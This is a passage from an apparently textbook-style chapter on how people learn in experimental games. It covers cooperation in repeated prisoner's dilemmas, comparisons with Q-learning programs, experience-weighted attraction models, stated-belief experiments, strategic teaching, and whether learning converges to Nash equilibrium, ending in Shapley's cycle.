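The model does not always predict a single outcome. Everyone in the simulations follows the same learning rule, but they meet different partners, and small early differences can grow. Someone who happens to start by cooperating with a cooperator will cooperate more, which gives later partners a reason to cooperate too, and defection can spread in the same way.

For example, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated groups of 14 people in Dal Bó and Fréchette's game with δ = 1/2 and a payoff of 48, where Δ is 0.11. After 10,000 supergames, cooperation in the middle 90 percent of groups ranged from 0 to 79 percent. In groups of 1,000, it still ranged from 24 to 60 percent. The range for these larger groups narrowed to 44 to 49 percent only when every supergame had exactly the expected length.

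Real sessions vary in a similar way. Where Δ was between 0 and 0.15, the middle 90 percent of sessions had average cooperation rates from 15 to 70 percent, compared with 21 to 65 percent in simulations of the same sessions. Experiments in this literature commonly run three sessions of a game, which can give a misleading picture when Δ is in this range. Two groups of similar people can also cooperate at very different rates.

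### Learning actions or learning strategies

The simple learning rules that worked for ultimatum bargaining and card games do not work here if players apply them to single rounds. Within a round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so a player using fictitious play to predict the partner's next action will always defect. A reinforcement learner may cooperate for a while after early luck, but defecting earns more against any given rate of cooperation by the partner.

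Neither rule includes δ, although δ has a large effect on experienced players. The reward for cooperating comes in later rounds, when the partner responds, so a rule that credits each action only with its current payoff leaves that reward out.

Some modellers therefore assume that people learn about strategies such as Grim or tit for tat and judge each by what it earns over many rounds. In 2005 Nobuyuki Hanaki and three colleagues built such a model, which also generates the players' initial leanings towards each strategy. In 2014 Christos Ioannou and Julian Romero developed a way to apply belief learning to repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) notes that simulated learners in both studies can come to cooperate.

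Learning about strategies creates two new problems. The number of possible strategies is enormous, so the modeller has to choose a short list. Players also see only their partner's actions, not the strategy behind them. If a partner cooperates in every round, the player cannot tell whether the partner is using Grim, tit for tat or unconditional cooperation unless someone defects.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested two models in which players choose from a short list of strategies. In one, players reinforced the strategies of always defecting, Grim and tit for tat according to their total payoffs. In the other, adapted from Dal Bó and Fréchette, players formed beliefs about how many partners used tit for tat and how many always defected. Both models allowed for occasional mistakes. Their prediction errors on new sessions were 0.0175 and 0.0191, significantly worse than the 0.0138 of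 the model in which players learn only their opening move. One likely reason is that fixed strategies prescribe a definite response after one player has cooperated and the other has defected, whereas real players cooperate about a third of the time in that situation.

In the most successful model, players learn only which action to take in the first round, and they judge that action by their payoff from the whole supergame. Letting them also learn how to respond in later rounds did not improve the model's predictions. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder suggest that people may not learn these responses because there is little to gain. In their simulations, a player who never learned earned at most 43.6 points per session. One who learned how to begin earned 54.3, and one who also learned how to respond earned 55.4.

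### What players expect of each other

A mechanical rule can succeed even if people do not learn mechanically. In *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2020) asked players what they expected others to do. The 394 students at Purdue University played 25 supergames with δ = 3/4 and Dal Bó and Fréchette's payoffs. At the start of each supergame, each student chose one of ten complete strategies, which the computer then played. In the first and last supergames, students also estimated what share of the others had chosen each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates.

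Before meeting any opponent, the students played ten practice supergames against themselves and spent five minutes trying out pairs of strategies. Their first choices were already well adapted to the game. When mutual cooperation paid 32, 68 percent chose a strategy that began with defection, compared with 30 percent when it paid 48. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's formula implies that 59 and 45 percent of beginners would start with defection in these two games, a much smaller difference.

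The students' average beliefs also matched the actual choices fairly well. On average, students overestimated cooperation when it paid 32 and slightly underestimated it when it paid 48, but both errors shrank by the last supergame. Their first strategies earned, on average, about 95 percent of what the best strategy would have earned against the others' actual choices.

These results favour a more rational interpretation, in which people form reasonable expectations, respond to them, and correct their mistakes with experience. *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* also describes a study by Masaki Aoyagi and colleagues, who asked participants for their beliefs in every round of later supergames. They too concluded that most people chose strategies that did well given their beliefs, although the researchers had to infer beliefs about strategies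 from beliefs about single actions.

The evidence that students responded well to their own beliefs is weaker than it looks. Only 25 percent chose the exact best reply in the first supergame. Gill and Rosokha counted a choice as a "good response" if its expected payoff was within 3.15 percent of the best, a cut-off they chose so that exactly half of the students would qualify.

When mutual cooperation paid 32, 51 percent of students chose a good response, compared with 23 percent expected from random choice among the ten strategies. The random-choice figure is calculated from how often each strategy was a good response. The corresponding figures were 59 and 43 percent for a payoff of 40, and 41 and 37 percent for a payoff of 48. In the game that most favours cooperation, students thus did hardly better than random choice by this measure, mainly because several strategies earned nearly the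 same.

The practice period also makes it harder to tell why the students began well. Because they practiced by playing both sides, they may have reasoned out the value of lasting cooperation, or they may simply have learned from the practice payoffs which choices produced high totals.

Both beliefs and recent events affected later choices. Students who were more optimistic in the first supergame cooperated more throughout the session, even after Gill and Rosokha controlled for their first choice of strategy. If the partner in the previous supergame had started by cooperating, a student was about 8 percentage points more likely to start the next one by cooperating. Each extra round in the previous supergame raised that likelihood by 0.7 percentage points. A fully rational player would learn something from the partner's choice but nothing about δ from the length, because the experimenters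 had announced δ and drew the lengths at random. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's payoff-based rule predicts the response to length.

### People and learning algorithms

If people learned to cooperate purely by trial and error, a computer program that learns this way should end up behaving like them. Kasberger and colleagues compared people with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Their twelve games used Dal Bó and Fréchette's payoffs with δ equal to 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. They recruited 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam for four games that nobody had yet tested on people, and took the other human data from earlier experiments.

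In the basic version, a Q-learning program keeps an estimate of the long-run value of cooperating and of defecting after each possible outcome of the previous round. After each action, it moves the relevant estimate 15 percent of the way towards the sum of the payoff and δ times its highest estimate for the next round. Q-learning therefore takes later rounds into account, unlike the action-learning rules that fail in this game. The program usually chooses the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less and less often as training goes on. Two programs trained together until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds or they had played a billion rounds in total.

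Both people and programs cooperated more when δ and the payoff for mutual cooperation were higher. But people cooperated more than the programs in all twelve games, significantly more in eight. With δ = 0.75 and a payoff of 40, people cooperated about 60 percent of the time and the programs less than 1 percent. Programs that explored much more during training cooperated more than people when δ was 0.95 and the payoff was 40 or 48, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points.

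People and the programs also cooperated in different ways. In the four games where δ was at least 0.9 and the payoff at least 40, Grim and tit for tat accounted for 83 to 95 percent of the estimated human strategies. The programs often learned win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round. They also learned a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected, so two programs using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both strategies cooperate in the round after mutual defection, which people did only 5 percent of the time in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data.

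Part of this difference came from how the programs trained. When Kasberger and colleagues changed the programs' partners within groups of ten, as in their human experiments, Grim became the programs' main cooperative strategy. But the gap in cooperation between programs and humans widened, because the programs' cooperation fell to below 10 percent in every game except those with δ = 0.95 and a payoff of at least 40.

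Kasberger and colleagues measured the programs' behaviour only after training, so the comparison does not test how people learn during a session. But it is evidence against the idea that people come to the laboratory with no inclination towards any strategy and learn to cooperate from payoffs alone. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model does not require this assumption, because its fixed probabilities after the first round already make players return cooperation and punish defection. Q-learning programs have to learn these responses, while people seem to bring them to the laboratory and use experience mainly to learn whether to start by cooperating.

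## Do players learn from payoffs, from beliefs or from rules?

Players in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model of cooperation react only to what they have earned, while players in Dal Bó and Fréchette's model form beliefs about their partners. Both models produce more cooperation in games where cooperation is profitable, so the success of either model doesn't settle how people learn.

How people learn affects how far they are from full rationality. A belief learner chooses the best reply to a crude expectation of what others will do, while a reinforcement learner forms no expectation at all. If an experimenter announced that an action now paid half as much, a belief learner would adjust in the next round, but a reinforcement learner would first have to take the action and receive the lower payoff.

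In the lecture slides *Behavioral Economics*, Crawford (2013) points out that even players in belief-learning models implicitly treat their opponents' behaviour as fixed, although they know that they are changing their own.

### Payoffs a player did not receive

Fictitious play can be rewritten as a kind of reinforcement. The average of what an action would have earned against each of the opponent's past choices equals the action's expected payoff if the player's beliefs match the frequencies of those choices. A belief learner therefore behaves like a reinforcement learner who gives actions not taken full credit for what they would have earned.

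Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, used this link to build a model that contains both kinds of learning. In experience-weighted attraction (EWA), each action j has an attraction, Aⱼ(t), after round t. The payoff πⱼ(t) is what the action earned in that round, or would have earned given what the opponent did. After each round the player updates two quantities:

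N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1

Aⱼ(t) = [φN(t − 1)Aⱼ(t − 1) + wⱼπⱼ(t)] / N(t)

The weight wⱼ is 1 for the action the player took and δ for every other action. The rest of the notation is as follows:

- δ (delta) is the weight on payoffs the player did not receive. It has nothing to do with the continuation probability, which has the same symbol.
- φ (phi) is the share of an old attraction that survives a round. It is low if the player forgets quickly, or thinks that old results no longer apply.
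- N(t) measures accumulated experience in rounds. Its starting value, N(0), determines how much the player's initial leanings count against new results.
- ρ (rho) is the share of past experience that survives a round. If it equals φ, attractions are averages of payoffs, and if it is 0, they are running totals.
- Aⱼ(0) is the action's attraction before play begins.

The player then chooses an action using the logit formula from quantal response equilibrium, with attractions in place of expected payoffs and the same precision parameter λ.

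When δ and ρ are both 0, the model is reinforcement learning with accumulating payoffs, as in Roth and Erev's rule, except that their rule turns propensities into probabilities by dividing each one by their sum. When δ is 1 and ρ equals φ, the model is belief learning. In that case, a φ of 1 gives fictitious play, and a φ of 0 gives a player who expects the opponent to repeat the last move.

Sheila and Bruce's team game shows the effect of δ. Slacking pays 3, and hard work pays 5 if the other person also works hard but nothing otherwise. Suppose Sheila starts with an attraction of 3 for each action and N(0) = 1. In the first round she slacks, earns 3 and sees Bruce work hard, so hard work would have earned her 5. With φ = ρ = 1, N rises to 2. The attraction of slacking becomes (3 + 3)/2 = 3, and that of hard work becomes (3 + 5δ)/2.

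| Type of learning | δ | Attraction of slacking | Attraction of hard work | Chance of working hard next (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 18% |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 3 | 2.75 | 44% |
| Belief learning | 1 | 3 | 4 | 73% |

Before the round, her chance of working hard was 50 percent. The last row is equivalent to ordinary belief learning. An attraction of 3 for hard work corresponds to a belief that Bruce works hard 60 percent of the time. Seeing him do so once raises the belief to 80 percent and the attraction to 4, which is 80 percent of 5. Seeing Bruce work hard makes her more likely to work hard only if δ is above 0.6. If ρ were 0, payoffs would add up instead of being averaged, and the reinforcement learner's chance of working hard would fall to 5 percent.

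Camerer and colleagues interpret δ as the strength of a slow mental process that compares the player's payoff with what other choices would have earned. A faster, automatic process reinforces whatever the player did. If they are right, people under time pressure should behave more like reinforcement learners.

### Which model predicts better?

Camerer and Ho estimated EWA on part of the data from constant-sum games, a coordination game in which payoffs depend on the group's median choice, and the guessing game, then predicted the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so a payoff a player missed counted about half as much as one received. Estimates of φ were between about 0.8 and 1, and those of ρ ranged from 0 up to φ. The tests generally rejected both pure reinforcement and pure belief learning in favour of EWA, though belief models did better in some of the constant-sum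 games.

The working-paper version, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), reports that reinforcement models often fit the estimation data better than belief models but then predicted the held-out data less accurately.

Studies of the constant-sum games disagree about how players learn. Mookherjee and Sopher found little evidence that players were responding to beliefs based on past frequencies. Camerer and Ho found that belief models did better in some cases. In their later review, Camerer and colleagues concluded that reinforcement does as well as EWA in games with mixed equilibria.

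A larger comparison in that review helps explain the disagreement. For each of seven games, Camerer and colleagues estimated the models on 70 percent of the subjects and predicted the choices of the other 30 percent. The table gives the log-likelihood of those predictions, and values closer to zero are better. Self-tuning EWA is a later version of EWA.

| Game | Choices predicted | Reinforcement | Belief learning | EWA | Self-tuning EWA |
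|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 580 | −2,504 | −2,051 | −2,042 | −2,119 |
| Price setting | 160 | −561 | −465 | −443 | −445 |
| Coordination on the median | 160 | −105 | −95 | −83 | −104 |
| "Continental divide" coordination | 315 | −557 | −565 | −460 | −470 |
| Constant-sum games | 960 | −1,392 | −1,405 | −1,387 | −1,382 |
| Patent race | 1,760 | −1,864 | −2,279 | −1,878 | −1,897 |
| Entry into two markets | 739 | −429 | −471 | −437 | −436 |
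| All seven, shared parameters | 4,674 | −9,128 | −7,935 | −7,100 | −6,852 |

In Mookherjee and Sopher's constant-sum games, the best and worst models in the table are only 23 points apart over 960 choices. The best model gave players' actual choices a typical probability of 23.7 percent, and the worst gave them 23.1 percent. Data like these are weak evidence about how people learn, whichever model fits slightly better. The hybrid model, EWA, had no advantage in Erev and colleagues' random constant-sum games either, where it predicted slightly less well than the simpler reinforcement models.

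In other games the models differ clearly, but which one does better depends on the game. Belief learning is 453 points ahead of reinforcement in the guessing game. Most players there win nothing in a round, so they receive no reinforcement, but they can see that a lower number would have won. In the patent race, reinforcement is 415 points ahead. EWA is never more than 14 points behind the best model in any single game, which is its main practical advantage.

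That advantage shrinks when the games have to share parameters. EWA's total score is −6,730 when the parameters are estimated separately for each game, and it drops to −7,100 when all seven games share every parameter except the precision λ. The weight people give to missed payoffs (δ) thus seems to vary from game to game. Estimates from 20 data sets were scattered over most of the possible range, although many of those from games with mixed equilibria had a low δ. A forecaster would therefore not know which values to use in a new game.

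### Rules that change with experience

Self-tuning EWA addresses this problem and the complaint that EWA has too many parameters. In *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, Ho, Camerer and Chong replaced most of the parameters with formulas that depend on what the player has seen, leaving only λ to estimate.

The most important formula detects change. It compares the opponent's latest action with the frequencies of all the opponent's actions so far, and adds up the squared differences to give a surprise index, S. The decay parameter is then φ = 1 − S/2. Suppose an opponent has taken the same action for nine rounds and switches in the tenth. The old action now has a frequency of 0.9 and the new one 0.1, so S = 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 and φ = 0.19. The player reduces the old attractions by about four fifths. If the opponent had repeated the old action, S would have been 0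 and the player would have kept them in full.

The weight δ equals φ in games with an equilibrium in fixed actions. In games whose only equilibrium is mixed, δ is φ divided by the number of actions used in that equilibrium. As opponents settle down, φ rises towards 1, and so does δ, at least in the first kind of game. The player gradually turns from something like a reinforcement learner into a belief learner. Stahl's players in the guessing game also changed how they chose, but they moved towards rules that had done well, whereas here the change follows a fixed formula.

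When each model uses the same parameters for all seven games, self-tuning EWA predicts best. The action it rates most likely matches the player's choice 51 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for EWA, 46 for reinforcement and 40 for belief learning. Reinforcement beats belief learning on this measure but has a much worse log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Self-tuning EWA does almost as well when a model of limited reasoning supplies the starting attractions in place of first-round data, with a log-likelihood of −6,986. This supports using a reasoning model for the first round and a learning model afterwards.

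Camerer and colleagues had tried out different formulas on these same games, which could partly explain the self-tuning model's success. To check, they announced at conferences in 2001 that they would analyse any data people sent them by the end of the year. The first data set they analysed had 80 choices to predict, from another guessing game. Belief learning and ordinary EWA both scored −279, self-tuning EWA −309 and reinforcement −344. The self-tuning model did reasonably well on this small sample, but it was not the best.

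### Asking players what they expect

Researchers can see a player's payoffs but not their beliefs, so when they test a belief learning model they usually test two assumptions together: that people respond to their beliefs, and that they form those beliefs by counting past actions. If the model predicts poorly, either assumption may be wrong. Nyarko and Schotter (2000), in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, separated the two by asking players in every round how likely each of their opponent's actions was.

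New York University students played a constant-sum game for 60 rounds, against either the same opponent or changing ones.

| | Player 2 takes Green | Player 2 takes Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 takes Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Player 1 takes Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

In equilibrium, each player chooses Green 40 percent of the time. Nyarko and Schotter paid players for accurate beliefs using a quadratic scoring rule, which sets a penalty that grows with the square of the error. A player who thinks the opponent will choose Green with probability b, and reports r, expects a penalty proportional to b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r². This is smallest when r = b, so a player who wants the highest average earnings does best to report honestly.

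If player 1 thinks player 2 will take Green with probability b, Green is worth 5b − 2 points more than Red. Under fictitious play, b hardly moves after many rounds. If the opponent has taken Green in 16 of 40 rounds, one more Green raises b from 40 to 41.5 percent and makes Green better by only 0.07 points. Fictitious play with noisy choice then predicts little but a nearly constant mix, whereas the players kept switching actions, often abruptly. The fitted EWA and reinforcement models also failed to capture this switching, mostly predicting a fairly smooth average of each player's choices.

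Players' stated beliefs changed much more than beliefs computed from counts of the opponent's past choices. When Nyarko and Schotter used stated beliefs instead of the counts in a belief-learning model, the model tracked both the choices and their changes from one round to the next. Among the 28 people with a fixed opponent, the stated-belief model did better than EWA for 22 and better than reinforcement for 20. For one player, stated beliefs implied a nearly certain choice in almost every round, while fictitious play predicted about an even split throughout. The contrast was less sharp for some of the people who met changing opponents, though the stated-belief model still did better overall.

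EWA has six parameters in this game besides precision, so it did not lose for lack of flexibility. But the comparison somewhat favored the stated-belief model, which received new information from the player each round while the other models did not. A player who has already decided on Green may also report a belief that justifies the decision. And a forecaster cannot use the model to predict future play without knowing what players will believe at that time.

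The experiment supports the part of belief learning closest to rational choice, since people's actions broadly fit what they say they expect. The mechanical part, which assumes that people expect whatever has been most frequent so far, fits badly. Their expectations may come from guesses about patterns, as in Arthur's description of inductive reasoning, and a simple count of past actions would not capture those guesses.

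### People against programmed learners

If a learning model is correct, people who unknowingly play against it should produce the same results as people who play against each other. Shachat and Swarthout (2002) ran this test in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, and also reviewed earlier experiments in which people played against fixed strategies and learning programs.

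People can exploit opponents who are predictable enough. In a 1961 experiment by Bernhardt Lieberman, the experimenter played the equilibrium mix for 100 rounds and then, without telling the subjects, changed to an even split. They took the best reply about 20 percent of the time just after the change and about 70 percent by the end. The best reply lay in the same direction as the equilibrium, so they could have been moving towards either. In 1972 John Fox chose a computer strategy that put the best reply and the equilibrium on opposite sides of an even split. People moved slowly away from the equilibrium and towards the best reply, which they took about 75 percent of the time late in the 200 rounds.

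Fictitious play without noise is also easy to exploit, because it tends to repeat one action for long stretches. David Messick showed in 1967 that people earned substantially more against such a program than equilibrium play would guarantee, and even more when the program used only the last five rounds. In 2001 Giorgio Coricelli found the same weakness in O'Neill's card game, where people beat fictitious play significantly more often than they beat each other. Human opponents therefore do not follow simple fictitious play, since they would lose just as badly if they did.

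Shachat and Swarthout used two learning rules, Erev and Roth's reinforcement rule and EWA, which choose at random and are therefore harder to exploit. They took the rules' parameters from games between people. In their first game, Pursue-Evade, one player wins what the other loses, and both should choose Left two thirds of the time. In the second, Gamble-Safe, each player can take a sure payoff of 1 or gamble on an action that pays 2 or 0, depending on what the opponent does. In the only equilibrium, both gamble half of the time.

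New subjects then played each other for 23 rounds, after which a program secretly replaced each person's opponent. The program showed its moves only after both people had chosen, so subjects could not detect the switch from the timing of the moves.

People played much the same way against programs as against other people, except most clearly in one role in Pursue-Evade, where the mix of choices was significantly different against both programs. The programs, however, did not behave like the people they replaced. When a person chose Left more often than the equilibrium share, the program's choices usually moved towards the best reply, in an almost linear relationship. This relationship did not appear between pairs of people or between two copies of a program, so simulations alone would not have revealed it.

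The programs reacted reliably but weakly. When one person in Gamble-Safe always took the sure payoff, the reinforcement program still chose the best reply only about 70 percent of the time. The programs earned no more or less than people in the same position in four of six comparisons, and significantly less in the other two.

Gamble-Safe also produced behaviour that EWA could not fit. In two of the human pairs, one player settled on the sure payoff while the other always gambled. The cautious player could have doubled their earnings by gambling too. Whatever the parameters, EWA gave the safe choice a probability so close to zero that Shachat and Swarthout could not estimate the model for this game and left it out. The cautious players may have been following a rule of taking the sure payoff, regardless of their beliefs or the payoffs they passed up.

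Together with Nyarko and Schotter's findings, the experiment suggests that people change their minds abruptly, while the models adjust gradually. The experiment is weaker evidence against the learning rules themselves, because all copies of a program shared one set of parameters, estimated from all the players together. The average of several players who change quickly but at different times may look like one player who changes slowly.

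### Learning the game itself

Experimenters can also test what people learn from by withholding information that belief learners need but reinforcement learners do not. In Erev, Roth and Slonim's study, pairs without this information played much like pairs who had it, which favours learning from payoffs. The informed players may still have used what they knew, because two different learning processes can produce similar average behaviour.

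Mamoru Kaneko and Jude Kline's inductive game theory starts from players who know nothing about the structure of the game. They experiment, remember what happened, and use those memories to form a view of the game. With Ai Takeuchi and Yukihiko Funaki, Kaneko and Kline studied the idea in a laboratory experiment that withheld all payoff information and had people play with and without switching roles. Someone who always plays the same role can discover only that role's payoffs, while someone who has played both can also work out the partner's payoffs and use them to predict what the partner will want to do. In this theory, players first learn from payoffs and then use what they have learned to reason about the game.

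### Why the true rule is hard to identify

In 2001 Timothy Salmon checked whether the usual statistical tests could identify players' learning rules by applying them to data from simulated players whose rules he knew. Shachat and Swarthout cite his results as showing that the tests very often reject a true model or accept a false one. Camerer and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same work and a related study. They say that if people were pure belief or reinforcement learners, EWA estimates would generally reveal it, for many games and with a reasonable amount of data. Both readings can be right if the tests' success depends heavily on the game, as the narrow gaps in the constant-sum games suggest.

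Reinforcement learning and fictitious play are also hard to tell apart for a mathematical reason. Ed Hopkins showed in 2002 that certain versions of reinforcement learning and noisy fictitious play follow nearly the same equation on average. According to Crawford, the two rules then produce the same average adjustments over time, even though fictitious play responds in each round to details that reinforcement learning ignores. A graph of average choices over 100 rounds therefore gives little evidence of which rule produced it. Individuals' reactions to single events give better evidence, as do games in which the payoffs players missed differ greatly from those they received.

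Pooling data from different people can also make it look as if they are learning when they are not. Suppose Ann chooses A 80 percent of the time and Bob 20 percent, and neither ever learns anything. In the pooled data, players choose A 68 percent of the time after choosing A and 32 percent of the time after choosing B. A researcher who treats Ann and Bob as copies of one person will conclude that taking an action makes it more likely next time, as reinforcement learning predicts when payoffs are positive, when the previous choice only helps to reveal whether the player is Ann or Bob.

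Nathaniel Wilcox showed in 2006 that this bias can be severe and tends to favour reinforcement over belief learning. Camerer and colleagues mention an earlier version of his result, in which differences between people lowered the estimate of δ in games with mixed equilibria, and accept that this may explain why low values so often fit those games. So people may pay more attention to missed payoffs than the published estimates imply.

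Researchers have dealt with the problem in two main ways. One is to fit the model to each person separately, as Dal Bó and Fréchette, Embrey and colleagues, and Nyarko and Schotter did. This removes the bias from pooling but leaves few choices for estimating each person's parameters. The other is to let parameters vary across people and estimate how they are distributed. Wilcox found that this greatly reduced the bias even when the assumed distribution was wrong.

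The objection applies to some uses of a learning model more than others. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's single rule for everyone could predict cooperation in whole sessions and still misdescribe how most individuals learn.

### Players who teach

The learners described so far respond only to past play. A more sophisticated player might realise that the opponent is learning too, and act to influence what the opponent learns. Camerer, Ho and Chong call this strategic teaching.

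The team game shows when teaching another player is worthwhile. In the earlier example of fictitious play, Bruce and Sheila got stuck slacking, each with a count of two rounds of hard work and two of slacking. Suppose Sheila knows how Bruce learns, and she works hard for two rounds, earning nothing. Bruce has now counted four rounds of hard work and two of slacking. That is 67 percent hard work, above the 60 percent he needs, so he works hard from then on. Sheila loses 6 points over the two rounds and gains 2 in every later round, so she gains overall if more than five rounds remain when she starts. If she met a new partner each round, she would still bear the whole loss, but other people would get nearly all the benefit.

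John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran an experiment with a similar structure. Players chose one of seven effort levels, and their payoffs depended on their own effort and the lowest effort in the group. Everyone did best if all chose the highest level, but effort above the group's minimum was wasted. According to Crawford's summary of the results, play moved towards the least efficient equilibrium in all nine runs with large groups. In both runs with randomly changing pairs, efforts showed no clear trend and outcomes were moderately inefficient. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached the most efficient equilibrium.

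People with a fixed partner also learn more easily because they need to predict only one person, but that alone would not explain the result. If both players simply match the effort they saw last, the one who chose more drops to the other's level and the pair stays there. A pair can climb from a low start only if someone chooses more effort than currently pays. Crawford therefore argues that no model in which players evaluate single-round actions by their current payoffs can account for these pairs.

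Sophisticated EWA extends the learning model by assuming that some players follow EWA while others forecast what the EWA learners will do next and choose accordingly. In a guessing game where the target is two thirds of the average, a sophisticated player in a large group who expects the learners to average 21 guesses about 14. Guesses fall faster than ordinary learning models predict, and Camerer and colleagues report that adding sophisticated players improves the fit substantially.

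Teaching is most valuable to a player who stays in the game while opponents come and go. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (2006) tests this with data from 28 experimental sessions of repeated trust or market-entry games. Its learning model fitted the data much better than standard equilibrium models did. Most of the long-run players appeared to be sophisticated, and the short-run players became more so with experience.

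These long-run players resemble Rowena, who imitates tit for tat in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. But Colin works out an equilibrium and updates his beliefs about her type, whereas a teacher's opponents need only learn from what they see. Teaching can therefore produce reputations even if only one side looks ahead.

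## Does learning lead to equilibrium in the end?

If every sensible way of learning ended in equilibrium, learning models would support equilibrium analysis, because experienced players would end up there. If learning can end elsewhere or never settle, the two approaches compete. Nash's mass-action argument left this open by assuming stable shares of each strategy. Mailath gave a qualified yes, saying that people do eventually play a Nash equilibrium in a range of settings. However, theorists have also found simple games in which standard learning rules never settle down.

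### Two meanings of convergence

Suppose Rowena and Colin want to meet at either the café or the library. Each earns 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise, and both use fictitious play. Rowena starts with counts of 1 for Colin going to the café and 0.5 for the library, so she goes to the café. Colin starts with counts of 0.5 for Rowena going to the café and 1 for the library, so he goes to the library. After the first round, Rowena's counts are 1 and 1.5, so she goes to the library next, and Colin's are 1.5 and 1, so he goes to the café. They swap places every round and never meet.

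Each of them goes to each place half the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, but in that equilibrium they would meet in half of the rounds. Their play has converged in time average, meaning that the shares of past choices approach equilibrium shares. It has not converged in behaviour, because neither chooses at random. Brown and Rosenthal criticised O'Neill's data for the same reason.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that under fictitious play, the share of rounds in which players choose each action converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game (a constant-sum game whose payoffs add up to zero). Koichi Miyasawa extended this in 1961 to two-player games with two actions each, which include the café game.

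Convergence can be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it would take four times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this with a game in which each player has n actions. Depending on how the players break ties, halving the error can take about 2ⁿ times as many rounds, or roughly a thousand times as many with ten actions.

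Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, showed that rules of this type can fail even when players mainly want to coordinate. They also found that players coordinate in the long run if they eventually forget old rounds and occasionally act at random. In the café game, for example, if Rowena once goes to the wrong place by mistake, she meets Colin there, and based on their counts, both return to it in every later round.

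### Rational players who learn

Fictitious play is crude because each player assumes the opponent never changes. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied much more capable learners in an infinitely repeated game. Each player knows their own payoffs and starts by assigning probabilities to the strategies the opponent might be using for the whole game. The player chooses a strategy that is optimal given these beliefs and updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

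Kalai and Lehrer proved that players eventually predict future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy.

A small grain of truth can be enough because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose Colin gives a probability of 1 percent to the fixed rule Rowena is following and 99 percent to her tossing a coin every round. The rule predicts each of her choices with certainty, while the coin gives each a probability of one half. Colin's probability for the true rule rises to 91 percent after ten rounds and above 99.9 percent after twenty. If he had initially given the rule a probability of zero, it would have stayed at zero.

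Colin doesn't have to identify Rowena's strategy, since different strategies can produce the same choices. The theorem also doesn't determine which of the game's many equilibria the players reach.

It is hard to explain why the players' beliefs would contain a grain of truth. An infinitely repeated game has more strategies than even an infinite list could hold, and a player can give positive probability only to strategies on such a list. Rowena's strategy is also her best reply to her own beliefs about Colin, so he must give positive probability to a strategy that depends on what she believes about him, and she must do the same for his.

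John Nachbar proved in 1997 that if players' beliefs are broad and even-handed, they often cannot also contain a grain of truth. In matching pennies, for example, suppose each player can learn to predict every rule on some list of fixed rules. If Rowena's own rule is on the list, Colin will eventually predict her choices and win every round, so she would do better with a rule that is not on it. But if she uses such a rule, Colin's beliefs no longer contain a grain of truth.

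A player could avoid being predicted by choosing at random, but a rational player has no reason to randomise unless both actions are exactly equally good. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that this condition is fragile. In some very simple games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, rational players almost never learn to predict their opponents even approximately or come close to a Nash equilibrium.

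The theorem is also about infinite games. Sandroni and Werlang showed in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that in long but finite games, Kalai and Lehrer's condition does not guarantee even approximate equilibrium play. Every laboratory experiment is finite, so whether players reach equilibrium in one doesn't confirm or contradict the theorem.

Players may come closer to equilibrium by giving up some rationality. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* models players who each hold one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, test it often against recent play, and adopt a new one when it fails. Each player's strategy is always close to optimal given the current hypothesis, and in the long run play is near equilibrium most of the time. This resembles the inductive reasoning Arthur described, but it works partly because players search at random for new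 hypotheses, which can take a very long time.

### Shapley's cycle

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley gave the first example of a game in which fictitious play never converges, even in time average. In a relabelled version, Rowena and Colin each choose A, B or C. Rowena earns 1 if they choose the same letter. Colin earns 1 if he chooses the letter after hers, with A following C. All other payoffs are 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each letter one third of the time and earns 1/3 a round on average.

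Under fictitious play, Rowena chooses the letter Colin has chosen most often, and Colin chooses the letter after Rowena's most frequent one. Suppose both start with A and repeat their last choice when indifferent.

| Rounds | Rowena | Colin | Number of rounds | Who earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | Rowena |
| 2–3 | A | B | 2 | Colin |
| 4–7 | B | B | 4 | Rowena |
| 8–14 | B | C | 7 | Colin |
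| 15–26 | C | C | 12 | Rowena |
| 27–45 | C | A | 19 | Colin |
| 46–74 | A | A | 29 | Rowena |
| 75–118 | A | B | 44 | Colin |

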